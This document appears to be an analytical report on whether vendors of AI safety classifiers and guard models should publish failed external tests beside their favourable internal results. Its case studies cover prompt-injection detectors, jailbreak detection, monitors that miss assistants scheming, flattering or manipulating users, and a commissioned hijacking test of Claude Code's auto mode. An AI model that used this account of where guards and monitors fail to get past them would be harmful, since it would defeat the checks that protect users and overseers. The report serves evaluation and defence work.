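# Reporting Failed External Tests of AI Safety Classifiers Alongside Internal Results

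## Safety classifiers and the two kinds of test result

A safety classifier is a model that labels an input, an output, an action or an object as dangerous or acceptable. Examples include filters that stop chatbots from explaining how to build a bomb, scanners that look for guns at school entrances and, on a broad reading, hospital software that warns of sepsis. Developers usually test a classifier on data similar to the data they built it from, where it tends to do well. Some also test it on data from elsewhere, where it often does much worse, and then choose which result to put in the paper or advertisement. The question is whether a vendor that knows its classifier failed on outside data must say so beside the figure it advertises.

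Many of these classifiers are guard models, also called guardrails, which operators place around a language model. One guard may check the user's prompt before the language model processes it, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. If the language model works as an agent that sends e-mails or makes payments through software tools, a guard can check those actions too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists the model's internal computations and written reasoning as things operators can monitor. It rates input and output filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks.

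A company that buys a guard model can seldom repeat the maker's tests, because it rarely has a large labelled collection of attacks and may not know what data the model was trained on. It relies on the headline metric, the figure the maker puts first in a paper, advertisement or model card (a short structured document stating what a model is for, how its maker built it and how it performs). A regulator judging whether a safeguard is good enough may well start from the same figure. Most members of the public never see it, though they bear the consequences of both kinds of error, dangerous answers that get through and innocent questions that are refused.

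### What the scores measure

Most classifiers give each case a score, and the deployed classifier raises an alarm when that score is above the operating threshold. The true-positive rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of dangerous cases that the classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much alone. For example, a classifier that flags everything catches every attack but also flags every harmless case.

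The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. It does not depend on a choice of threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing classifiers and appealing as a headline result. But a deployed classifier runs at one particular threshold, and a good AUROC does not guarantee that this threshold is a good one.

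Someone who has to deal with the alarms will care more about the positive predictive value, or precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. It depends on how common dangerous cases are. If *p* is their share of all cases, then

positive predictive value = (*p* × true-positive rate) / (*p* × true-positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate).

When *p* is small, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones even at a low false-positive rate, because there are so many harmless cases. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect on detectors for noticing when instructions planted in an e-mail or a web page have turned an agent against its user. One of their detectors had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879. When they set its threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data and assumed that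 attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, its positive predictive value was 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every real one. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and none varied that share.

A high positive predictive value can also mislead. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, points out that a guard can reach a high value by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content.

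### Internal and external validation

The vocabulary for the two kinds of test comes largely from medicine. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) defines internal validation as testing on the same patient population used to develop the model, and external validation as testing on a new set of patients, usually from another time or place. For safety classifiers, internal validation uses held-out data from the same sources as the training data, while external validation uses data from a source, site, population or period not used to build the model. External data are often out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ statistically from the training data, but not always. A second hospital with similar patients and the same machines may supply nearly the same data as the first.

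The most common internal test is the random split. The developer shuffles the data, trains the classifier on perhaps four fifths of it and tests it on the rest. Authors often call the test items independent because the classifier has never seen them. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call this label a misnomer because both parts come from the same dataset. They also warn that researchers who dislike the result can repeat the split until they get a better one.

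The common origin matters because a classifier can score well by recognising which collection a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembled 18 collections of prompts and merged two closely related ones for the tests. Of the resulting 17, six contained only malicious text and five only harmless text. A classifier trained on such a pool can learn that text laid out like the Enron e-mails (a standard research dataset of office correspondence from a collapsed American energy company) is harmless, and that text in the style of a known jailbreak collection is an attack. A random split puts Enron e-mails in both the training and test sets, so the shortcut also works in the test. It stops working on collections that were not in the training data, and Fomin found markedly lower scores on those.

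Van Calster and colleagues describe a starker case, a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays that reached an AUROC of 0.78 on a randomly split test set. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar patient characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on hospital factors such as scanner model and order priority, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance. Much of the model's apparent performance had come from the circumstances in which staff took the X-rays.

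A lower external score does not always expose a flaw of this sort. In a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in outside data. Van Calster and colleagues attribute about a third of the fall to the outside patients being more alike, and so harder to tell apart. They conclude that a single external test shows how a model performs in only one setting. A vendor is therefore entitled to explain a bad external result, but the buyer can weigh that explanation only if the vendor reports the result.

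### Four kinds of external failure

Classifiers fail on outside data for different reasons, and one external test may probe only one of them.

The subject matter or language of a test may be new to the classifier. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in ten African languages, built from questions that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts wrote to provoke unsafe answers. It was used to test the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that applies a written policy that its operator supplies. The model's F1 score, which combines the true-positive rate with the positive predictive value, was 97 in English and 78 when both the conversation and the policy were in an African language. The African-language texts were machine-translated, and although the researchers discarded poor translations, some of the drop may still come from the wording.

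New attack styles are a separate problem, because the harmful content may be familiar and only its form new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the examples of a request written in Morse code and a dangerous task broken into innocent-looking questions. A tester can collect such attacks from outside sources and run them against the classifier, or can hire people to study the classifier and keep changing their approach until something works. Fomin treats these as separate and complementary tests, and cites research in which adaptive attackers got past twelve recent defences. A good score on a fixed set of outside attacks is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can withstand attackers who adapt to it.

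Classifiers can also wrongly flag harmless text that looks dangerous. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", from a user worried about an exam. A test set made up only of attacks cannot reveal this weakness because it contains no harmless text. Among tests that include harmless prompts, results depend heavily on the choice of set and threshold. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, flagged 37% of reworded harmless prompts at thresholds that produced about 1% false alarms on ordinary harmless prompts. However, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports about 95% accuracy for the same guard on PHTest, another collection designed to provoke false alarms, so a vendor free to choose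 its external test could truthfully publish either figure.

Lastly, the share of dangerous cases may change. If attacks are rarer in service than they were in the test, a classifier's positive predictive value can fall sharply even if its true- and false-positive rates stay the same. Positive predictive value also depends on the make-up of the harmless cases. At the same 2% attack rate, the detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested had a positive predictive value of 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were deliberately difficult.

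### A worked example

In this invented example, a chat service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are harmful. In the vendor's internal test, the guard model caught 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. In an external test, which the vendor also ran, it caught 70% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones.

| | At the internal rates | At the external rates |
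|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 4,750 | 3,500 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 250 | 1,500 |
| False alarms | 9,950 | 49,750 |
| All alarms | 14,700 | 53,250 |
| Positive predictive value | about 32% | about 7% |

A buyer who planned from the internal figures and hired enough reviewers for 14,700 alarms would receive more than three times as many, and six times as many harmful prompts would get past the guard. The positive predictive value falls mainly because of the extra false alarms. If only the catch rate had fallen, to 70%, about 26% of alarms would still be correct, whereas a rise in the false-positive rate to 5% would alone lower that share to about 9%. A headline that gives only the share of attacks caught omits the share of alarms that are correct, which matters most to the people reading them.

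On a benchmark in which half the prompts are harmful, the same rates give a positive predictive value of 99% internally and 93% externally, which nearly hides the failure. If the real share of harmful prompts were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the internal rates would give a positive predictive value of about 9%, even though the classifier's skill had not changed.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar calculation for defences against impersonation and adds two cautions. First, the tolerable number of false alarms depends on how disruptive each one is. More may be acceptable when an alarm prompts a call back before a large bank transfer than when it blocks routine calls. Second, a false-positive rate measured on deliberately difficult harmless cases may be higher than the rate in ordinary traffic, so it should be adjusted before it goes into the formula. A vendor could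 fairly cite the second caution against publishing an external figure alone, but describing the external test data alongside the result would address it better than omitting the result.

### Three duties

"Vendors should disclose external failures" can mean at least three things. A vendor might have a duty to run an external test, a duty to publish the results of any it has run, or a duty to publish those results as prominently as its internal results.

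A rule that required vendors to publish test results but not to run external tests would give them a reason to avoid external testing, since a company that never tests its guard model on outside data has no failure to report. Six of the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited report no test on a second benchmark or source. Outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers never ran such a test or ran one and left out the result.

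A rule that required only testing would have the opposite weakness. Collins and colleagues believe that generally only favourable external validations are published, and suspect that developers are less willing to publish poor results for their own models, though they give no count. Some medical journals refuse papers on new models that lack an external validation. Collins and colleagues object that this requirement could encourage meaningless tests on unsuitable data, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that it may lead authors to selectively report one favourable setting. These objections apply at least as strongly to vendors, unless someone fixes the outside data and the pass mark in advance.

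Prominence is a separate matter from testing and publication. The vendor in the worked example could print its 70% and 5% in the appendix of a technical report and go on advertising 95% and 1%. It would have run the test and published the result, but most buyers would not know about it. Existing guidance hardly addresses prominence. The British AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advises developers to document evidence that their safeguards work, to have third parties gather or assess some of it, and to share the resulting justification with relevant outsiders, and perhaps redacted versions with the public. That covers testing and a qualified form of publication, but not how prominently a bad result should appear relative to a good one.

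The ten cases below come from AI guard models, machine-learning research, medicine, physical security, consumer law and regulation. Each bears on whether makers published an internal success and an external failure together, published them separately or suppressed one of them. The cases are not a random sample, so they can show how such reporting goes wrong and which remedies people have tried, but not how often it goes wrong.

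## Prompt classifiers and guard models on data from new sources

The first case covers text classifiers, from small detectors of attacks in prompts to the guard models that companies release publicly. Most did worse on data from new sources, some drastically, but it is less clear how much of each drop is due to the classifier itself.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

A developer who has already gathered labelled prompts from many sources can estimate how a classifier would do on a new source without collecting anything more. The method, leave-one-dataset-out testing, works as follows:

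1. Set aside one whole dataset, for example the Enron e-mails.
2. Train the classifier on all the other datasets.
3. Test it on the one set aside.
4. Put that dataset back, set aside the next one, and repeat until every dataset has had its turn.

With 17 datasets, the developer trains 17 classifiers and gets 17 results, each on the one dataset left out of that classifier's training. The developer can report these results separately or pool the predictions and compute a single AUROC. Ordinary cross-validation also repeats the training, but each time it holds out a random part of the prompts (often a fifth) instead of a whole dataset.

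Fomin, of the security company Zenity, compared the two methods on the prompt collections described earlier, which hold about 105,000 prompts. Fomin trained linear classifiers on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it processes a prompt. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. On the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, five-fold cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, and the official test sets of six of the datasets gave 0.997. Leave-one-dataset-out testing gave 0.912. At 0.912, a harmless prompt outscores a malicious one in about one pair in 11, compared with one in 250 under cross-validation. On three other language models, from Google and Alibaba, the AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.165.

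The fall varied a great deal between datasets. For the six with official test portions, Fomin reports these accuracies:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with the dataset held out | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
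| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns come from different samples of each dataset, so the drops in accuracy are approximate. On the Enron e-mails, all of them harmless, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. Results also differed between similar datasets. The classifier caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench when that dataset was held out, but only 43% of those in HarmBench. Results also depended on the underlying language model. A classifier using Llama's activations caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides malicious instructions in the output of software tools, while one using the smallest Qwen model's activations caught none.

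Did the classifiers really learn marks of the datasets? Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89% of the time on the same activations, and 97% of the time on a version that breaks the activations into more interpretable features. Fomin then checked how much of its weight each of those features kept when a dataset left the training pool. For feature *j* this retention is

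*r*ⱼ = the smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of (weight of *j* without dataset *i*) / (weight of *j* with all datasets).

A retention near 1 means the feature is useful whichever datasets are in the pool, while a retention near or below zero means its usefulness depended on one of them. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5. That cut-off is a choice, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the share of features below it from 14% to 56%.

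The classifier used some of the marks, but this does not prove that they caused the fall. When Fomin deleted the 14 features, the AUROC changed by only 0.001 because other features made up for them, and Fomin makes no causal claim. Another experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, with a gain of 21 points on one dataset and a loss of 34 on another. The signals that identify a dataset and those that identify an attack seem to overlap, which would explain why none of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap. Some of the fall probably comes from attacks that were new to the classifier rather than from shortcuts.

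The pooled figure of 0.912 combines scores from 17 separately trained classifiers whose best thresholds varied widely, so part of the fall may come from differences in score scale rather than worse ranking. Those differences would also affect an operator using one fixed threshold. Fomin also warns that the method makes the gap look too small when the datasets share a way of collecting prompts.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets and five classifier designs, and the AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92. All three work at Zenity, the same company that ran the earlier test, so the repetition is not independent. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), who are outside the company, report in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that the best detector varied across test sets. Large text-reading models performed best on familiar data and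 on the main outside set, but a simple word-based classifier was competitive on harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires the training data and the means to retrain. Each round took minutes for Fomin's linear classifiers, but a large guard model would need a separate, expensive training run for each dataset. In practice only the model's maker can do this, so outsiders who want to test a released guard have to find prompts it has not seen.

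### False alarms on security-related text

A detector can go on catching attacks and still fail on harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, looked for this failure in detectors of prompt injection, meaning text that tries to override the instructions a language model is supposed to follow. They trained three detectors on 27,093 prompts and tested them on 3,918 more from the same sources, just over half of them attacks. The usual headline metric in this field is the F1 score, whose formula is:

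F1 = 2 × positive predictive value × true-positive rate / (positive predictive value + true-positive rate).

F1 is high only when precision (the positive predictive value) and recall are both high. It doesn't count harmless prompts that the detector correctly lets through, and, like precision, it depends on how common attacks are in the test. The two stronger detectors, which Shire and Kim built on the small language models DeBERTa and DistilBERT, had F1 scores of 0.988 and 0.983 and wrongly flagged 1.2% and 2.5% of the harmless prompts.

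Shire and Kim then ran them on 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and the behaviour of language models. They selected 872 of these by topic from three public collections of conversations and instructions, and wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks. The false-positive rates were 38.3% for the DeBERTa detector and 47.0% for the DistilBERT one. On the public prompts alone they were 31% and 46%, so the prompts the researchers wrote do not account for the result. Wrong labels do not account for it either, since two annotators who independently checked 200 of the prompts agreed on 199 about whether the prompt was harmless.

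Raising the threshold did not help much, because the DeBERTa detector gave many harmless prompts high scores. In one training run, 32% of them scored 0.9 or more out of 1. Shire and Kim tried the whole range of thresholds and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts. The lowest flagging rates they could reach while keeping F1 at that level averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT. A crude keyword matcher caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the main test but flagged 23% of the security-related prompts, which suggests that security vocabulary triggers many of the alarms.

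Shire and Kim tried to reduce false alarms by adding harmless prompts with attack-like wording to the training data. False alarms nearly disappeared on the prompts they had written themselves, but the rate stayed far above 10% on prompts from public sources. A vendor that tested such a fix only on its own difficult examples would wrongly conclude, and report, that it had solved the problem.

Four detectors from other makers, run at their default thresholds, did not escape the problem:

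| Detector | F1 on the main test | False-positive rate on security-related prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained for PIDS-Bench | 0.988 | 38% |
| DistilBERT, trained for PIDS-Bench | 0.983 | 47% |
| Word-frequency classifier, trained for PIDS-Bench | 0.966 | 41% |
| ProtectAI's injection detector | 0.904 | 22% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 0.569 | 18% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta) | 0.539 | 15% |

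Only the first three models were tested on familiar data in the main test, so the lower F1 scores from the rest are unsurprising. The two Meta models raised the fewest false alarms but caught only 42% and 37% of the attacks. Their training covers more than prompt injection, and they are better at other tasks. In Fomin's comparison, Llama Guard flagged 97% of openly harmful requests but only 29% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

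These rates don't predict how many false alarms an ordinary chat service would have, because few of its users discuss system prompts. A company that sells a chatbot to security engineers would see rates closer to these, and it couldn't anticipate them from the F1 score of 0.988.

### Released guards on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly downloadable guard models from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 created for the study. A guard should have refused 135 of the new prompts and allowed 10. Of the 135 harmful prompts, 47 were disguised as research questions and 28 as business requests. The other 60 fell into six categories of ten each, including social engineering, mental-health crises and direct requests for dangerous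 help.

Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but fell 57.2 points to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, from IBM, had the smallest fall, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that guard models should be judged mainly on how well they generalise, ahead of overall accuracy.

These accuracies are hard to compare directly because about 93% of the new prompts were harmful, against about 62% of the public ones. A guard that seldom flags anything gets most of its accuracy from harmless prompts, so its accuracy would fall on the new set even if it caught the same share of harmful prompts. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each guard caught. The ranges in the table cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

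| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's large drop remains after the correction. It caught nine in ten harmful prompts from public collections and about a third of the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point drop disappears, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half in each set, so its small gap reflects equally mediocre performance on both. It also classified only 66% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 91% for Qwen3Guard, but these errors barely lower its score on a set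 with ten harmless prompts. Publishing only the size of the gap would therefore mislead buyers about as badly as publishing only the score on public prompts.

Scores for Qwen3Guard and the larger Granite model may have dropped so much because of contamination, meaning that the public prompts, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Many of the public jailbreaks date from 2022 and 2023, long before these guards came out, and the guards with the best public scores lost the most. That pattern is consistent with contamination, but Young did not examine the training data and accepts that the study cannot prove it.

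Overfitting would produce the same pattern even if no prompts had been copied. The guard would have learned what public jailbreaks typically look like and would miss harmful requests written differently. In a related experiment, Young found that Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across seven versions of the instruction template around each prompt. The wording of the attacks stayed the same, so this shows only that the guard tolerates different instructions, though Young takes it as a sign that the guard understands harm.

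The new prompts may also simply be harder, and this explanation has the clearest evidence. The public prompts tend to be open requests for something harmful, such as malware, whereas the new ones have a hidden purpose. In one example, a person who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. A guard given only this message has little evidence of harm, and a careful human reviewer might let it through. Young reports high agreement between annotators on the labels, but the people who wrote the prompts expected them to get past guards. Young has also withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot easily check how many of the 135 prompts are clear cases. With so few prompts, each accuracy on the new set has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

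The study is therefore good evidence that high scores on public prompts did not carry over to these new ones, but weak evidence about why. Two guards also sometimes answered the harmful prompt instead of classifying it, a failure that accuracy figures don't capture. In some cases they wrote the disinformation article or manipulation script the prompt asked for. Young's automated count put the rate of answering instead of classifying at 13.6% of responses for NVIDIA's Nemotron guard and 11.1% for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B.

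Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided the contamination problem by training their own guards. They deliberately left seven kinds of bad behaviour by an AI assistant out of the training set of their benchmark, MOOD, and used a language model to check samples for leaks. They set the threshold so that a guard would flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations. At that threshold, a guard built on Google's Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations. Among the unseen kinds, it caught 82.7% of conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user, 49.9% of those with extreme flattery, 46.3% of jailbreaks and 37.1% of those in which the assistant schemed to avoid detection. It caught less than 3% in each of two sets about deception over software tools, and none of the conversations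 with insecure code.

Feng and colleagues study the difference between internal and external results, but the 38.8% average they report for the guard combines the two. The seven unseen kinds alone average 31.3%, so including the familiar set, an internal result, raises the average by more than seven points.

These guards had far less varied training data than a commercial product, so the 31% figure doesn't tell us how well Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard would perform. The experiment does show that a guard can fail badly on unseen behaviour when nobody has reason to suspect contamination. Feng and colleagues raised the average over the seven unseen kinds to 39% by adding detectors that flag any conversation unlike the training data, but this combination also flagged 98% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. In a simpler version with a similar problem, 20 harmless Swahili examples reduced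 that rate to 7.6%, but finding the problem required testing on Swahili.

### Updates to the language model

A guard that reads a language model's activations can fail when the company running the model replaces it with another version, even if the prompts stay the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear classifiers on one version of a language model and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then kept both fixed and switched to a later public version of the model. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in all 18, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the increase in false positives.

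The error can also go the other way. Between the first and second versions of the chat model Mistral 7B Instruct, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The false-positive rate also fell to about a twentieth of its earlier value, which an operator might well have welcomed.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine comparisons, but most of these replaced a raw language model with its chat version, a change few operators would make under a guard already in service. Among the other nine, which were mostly updates between versions already trained to follow instructions, the rate at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one. The two series also differed in data and prompt format, so the difference in results may have other causes. Shire and Kim brought the false-positive rate back to its target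 in all nine comparisons of the first series by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, which required no new labels.

Guards such as Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard read the text itself, so this failure does not affect them. For guards that read activations, an external validation holds only for the version of the language model that the tester used, and published results should name that version. Common typing errors can have a similar effect. When David and colleagues added about three per message, the catch rate of one activation-reading classifier fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-positive rate, though its AUROC was still above 0.99.

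### What makers publish

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) first reports an internal test, on which the larger of these two guards had an accuracy of 46.3% and OpenAI's unreleased in-house classifier had 52.2%. The scores are low partly because an answer counts as right only if the model applies every one of several policies correctly to the same text. A second table on the same page gives results on two public datasets. The larger guard had an F1 of 0.829 on a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, and 0.793 on ToxicChat, which consists of questions that real users put to a public chatbot. The in-house classifier and a general-purpose GPT-5 model both did slightly better on ToxicChat. In a short list of limitations that follows, OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can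 still outperform these guards.

The report is fairly candid, and its weak results are easy to find. But a buyer still can't calculate how much the guard's performance drops on unfamiliar data, because the internal and external tests use different measures. Both public datasets are also old enough that a recent model may have been trained on them, and OpenAI reports no check for this. The report includes results in 14 languages, but they come from general-knowledge questions, and OpenAI notes that they do not measure classification under a policy. UbuntuGuard, the African-language benchmark described earlier, did measure that.

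IBM Research's news article *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* announces that Granite Guardian models took six of the top ten places on the GuardBench ranking, the best of them with a score of 86%. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre built GuardBench from 40 datasets, five of them new, in English and four other languages. This is a respectable external test, since IBM did not choose the data and one of its researchers says the models did well on benchmarks the team had not tried. But the article gives only overall scores, with no false-positive rate and no dataset on which the models did badly. Its readers saw that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B ranked third, but not that it caught about half of the harmful prompts in Young's test, although both results can be true.

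Smaller makers may disclose less. According to Shire and Kim, the model cards of ProtectAI's detector and of DeBERTa-PI report results on private data that outsiders cannot verify. They also say that Meta reports Prompt Guard 2's results for safety classification as a whole, not for prompt injection at a controlled threshold. If so, the makers of these three detectors would not be telling buyers about the false-positive rates in the table above, or about Fomin's finding that ProtectAI's detector caught only 8% of attacks hidden in outside material such as e-mails.

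Developers of research classifiers are often more open about their own classifiers' failures, but they differ in how prominently they report them. Fomin shows the fall from 0.996 to 0.912 on external data in the first figure and the first results table. In a later paper from the same company, David and colleagues report 0.998 in the main table, mention the fall to between 0.81 and 0.92 on external data in one sentence below it, and leave the details to an appendix, so a reader who skims the tables will miss the fall.

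Third-party rankings could make up for what makers leave out, but some of those third parties have ties to a maker. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, and the comparison includes several of NVIDIA's own guards. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. It discloses the prompts it used for each model and charts missed attacks separately from wrongly blocked text, which is more than most makers do. However, all three of its datasets have been public since 2023 or 2024, so a guard may rank high partly because it was trained or tuned on them.

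A tester's choices can also determine how guards rank. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guards on 79,331 samples from four public datasets and ranked them by the share of unsafe text they caught. The 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen's guard came first with 84.0%, while Llama Guard 4 caught 33.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard 24.9%. But Qwen's guard also flagged about 46% of the harmless samples, which did not affect its rank. The guard has a middle label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the guard would have caught 46.8% and come tenth. They disclose this, and also that every harmless sample came from a single dataset, whose labels came from an automatic toxicity score.

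A detector can do well on one external dataset and fail on another. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai tested ten detectors on attacks hidden in e-mails and on attacks hidden in tables, with the same harmless prompts for comparison. Sentinel had the best F1 of the ten on the e-mails, 0.87, but 0.03 on the tables. PIGuard scored 0.86 on the e-mails and 0.91 on the tables. If Sentinel's maker were required to publish only one external result, it could report the 0.87 and omit the 0.03.

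## The zero attack rate published for Claude Code's auto mode

Sometimes the external result is the favorable one. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced that all 720 attempts to hijack its coding agent had failed in a test run by an outside firm. Less than three weeks later, a researcher got past the same safeguards with an attack that was not in the test, so both results can be true. The case raises the questions of what Anthropic should have published alongside the first result and whether the second obliged it to add anything.

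### How auto mode works

Claude Code is an agent that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask permission before each edit or command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions instead. Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Since version 2.1.283, new terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

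Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of defence. A probe scans what the agent reads, such as web pages and command output, and adds a warning if the text looks like a prompt injection. The classifier, a language model, then judges the actions the agent proposes. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve them, or the material the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

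### The commissioned test

Anthropic paid a firm called Trajectory Labs to test the agent on 72 scenarios, each with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent would read. Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs ran each one ten times and counted an attack as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or committing fraud. It also tested Codex, OpenAI's agent.

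| Agent and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% (0 of 720 for each model) |
| Latest Claude models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review mode | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access mode | 19.03% |

The attacks hardly ever worked even without the classifier, so the test could show very little about what the classifier adds. The 0.09% average in the second row is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, if it covers the same three Claude models. The attacks may have failed partly because they were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

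We can learn more about the safeguards from an internal test. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5 (a report on the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic describes 129 scenarios with attacks on an agent that uses a web browser. Attacks succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios with safeguards off and the model's extended reasoning on, and in none with auto mode on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported this second zero. Its title shows how readily people take a zero to mean that a problem is solved, although the article explains that the result depends on auto mode.

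### What zero successes can show

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

When none of 720 attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 0.4%. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. For 72 attempts, the bound is about 4%, or nearer 5% by some other standard formulas.

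The smaller number is the right one to use, because ten runs of the same scenario are not independent. They put the same attack to the same model in the same task, and differ mainly in the randomness of the model's responses. If an attack fails the first time because the model detects it, it will probably fail the other nine times. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 shows how strongly results can cluster. In a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, with the probes on and extended reasoning enabled, 7 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If successes were independent and equally likely in every scenario, the chance of all seven falling in one scenario would be about one in 7.5 million.

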